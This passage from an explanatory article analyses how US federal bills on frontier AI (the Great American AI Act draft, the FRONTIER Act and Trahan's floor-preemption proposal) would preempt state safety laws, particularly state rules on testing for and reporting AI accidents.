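Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a broader approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk was close to SB 53's, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that it dropped the single-incident rule. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a company does before it releases a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough.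 So California could not have required the engineer's company to test how its model reads sensors, and the draft would not have required this either.

States would have kept some other protections. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists rules on the use of AI after release, general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy, and product liability claims. So the families in the water case could still have sued, and a state could have regulated the utility.

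Bullock expects courts to read the ban broadly. He points to a case about a California law that banned the sale of certain meat. The Supreme Court treated that law as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. A state that banned the sale of unreliable models might lose for a similar reason, because a developer could comply only by changing how it trained them. Some commentators thought the draft would override only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would consider that a reasonable trade, because the federal government could set minimum standards and license auditors in ways that states can't. But he opposed the draft as written, mainly because it would also have blocked new state laws until 2029.

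### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill based on the draft's section on frontier models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident rule and adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

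In the first two areas, the ban applies only to catastrophic risks, so a state could still make developers test for sensor errors and publish the results. The incident reporting area is broader because it begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could include a chatbot's fatal medical advice. A state could use the reasoning in *Fischer* to argue that the examples that follow, such as stolen weights and loss of control, limit those words. If that argument failed, the state could not require developers to report such deaths, although the federal bill would not require it either.

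Trahan has since proposed a different rule. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The three versions would affect state rules on accidents differently, though no court has interpreted any of them:

| Version | What states could not do | State rule to test for accidents | State rule to report accidents |
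|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate model development, for three years | Probably blocked | Probably allowed for accidents after release |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency and audits, or on incident reporting | Probably allowed | Perhaps blocked |
| Trahan's summary, November 2026 | Have less protective laws than the federal one | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

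The list would also limit the bill's strongest power. Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The Secretary could not use this power to stop forty utilities from switching on a model that misreads sensors. A Commerce official could raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, but could not lower them or add a harm to the list.

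### Is SB 53 good enough for the whole country?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has argued that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It objects that nobody systematically checks whether developers keep their promises, that the promises can be almost empty, and that the government has no power to act in an emergency. It adds that a federal version would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake fairly quickly, while Congress can take years even when most members agree.

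The group's point about updating also applies to the list of harms, though the group did not criticise the list itself. If California legislators find that they should have included accidents, they can add them the following year, while a federal list might stay the same for a decade.

The FRONTIER Act would meet most of the group's objections, since it provides for outside audits, minimum standards for frameworks and emergency orders. It does less to keep the rules up to date. Trahan's office defended the June draft by saying its three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative who wrote HB 286, was unconvinced. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July bill's section on state laws has no time limit. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks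 that cross state lines to Congress and subjects such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, but large accidents don't clearly fit either category.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, wants one national standard. He warned that differing state definitions would create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules would be especially costly for small businesses. This is a better argument against state chatbot laws than against frontier laws, because few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI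 laws in general, so it shows little about the cost of adding one more harm to a frontier law.

A federal floor would let states cover accidents too, but courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. Suppose Illinois required developers to plan for accidents but set lower fines than Congress did. A judge who compared the two laws as a whole might find Illinois's weaker, while one who compared them harm by harm would let the Illinois rule on accidents stand, because the federal law would have none. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying that states may regulate any harm the federal list leaves out.

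By November 29 Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill. Obernolte hopes the House will pass it before Democrats take control of the chamber on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
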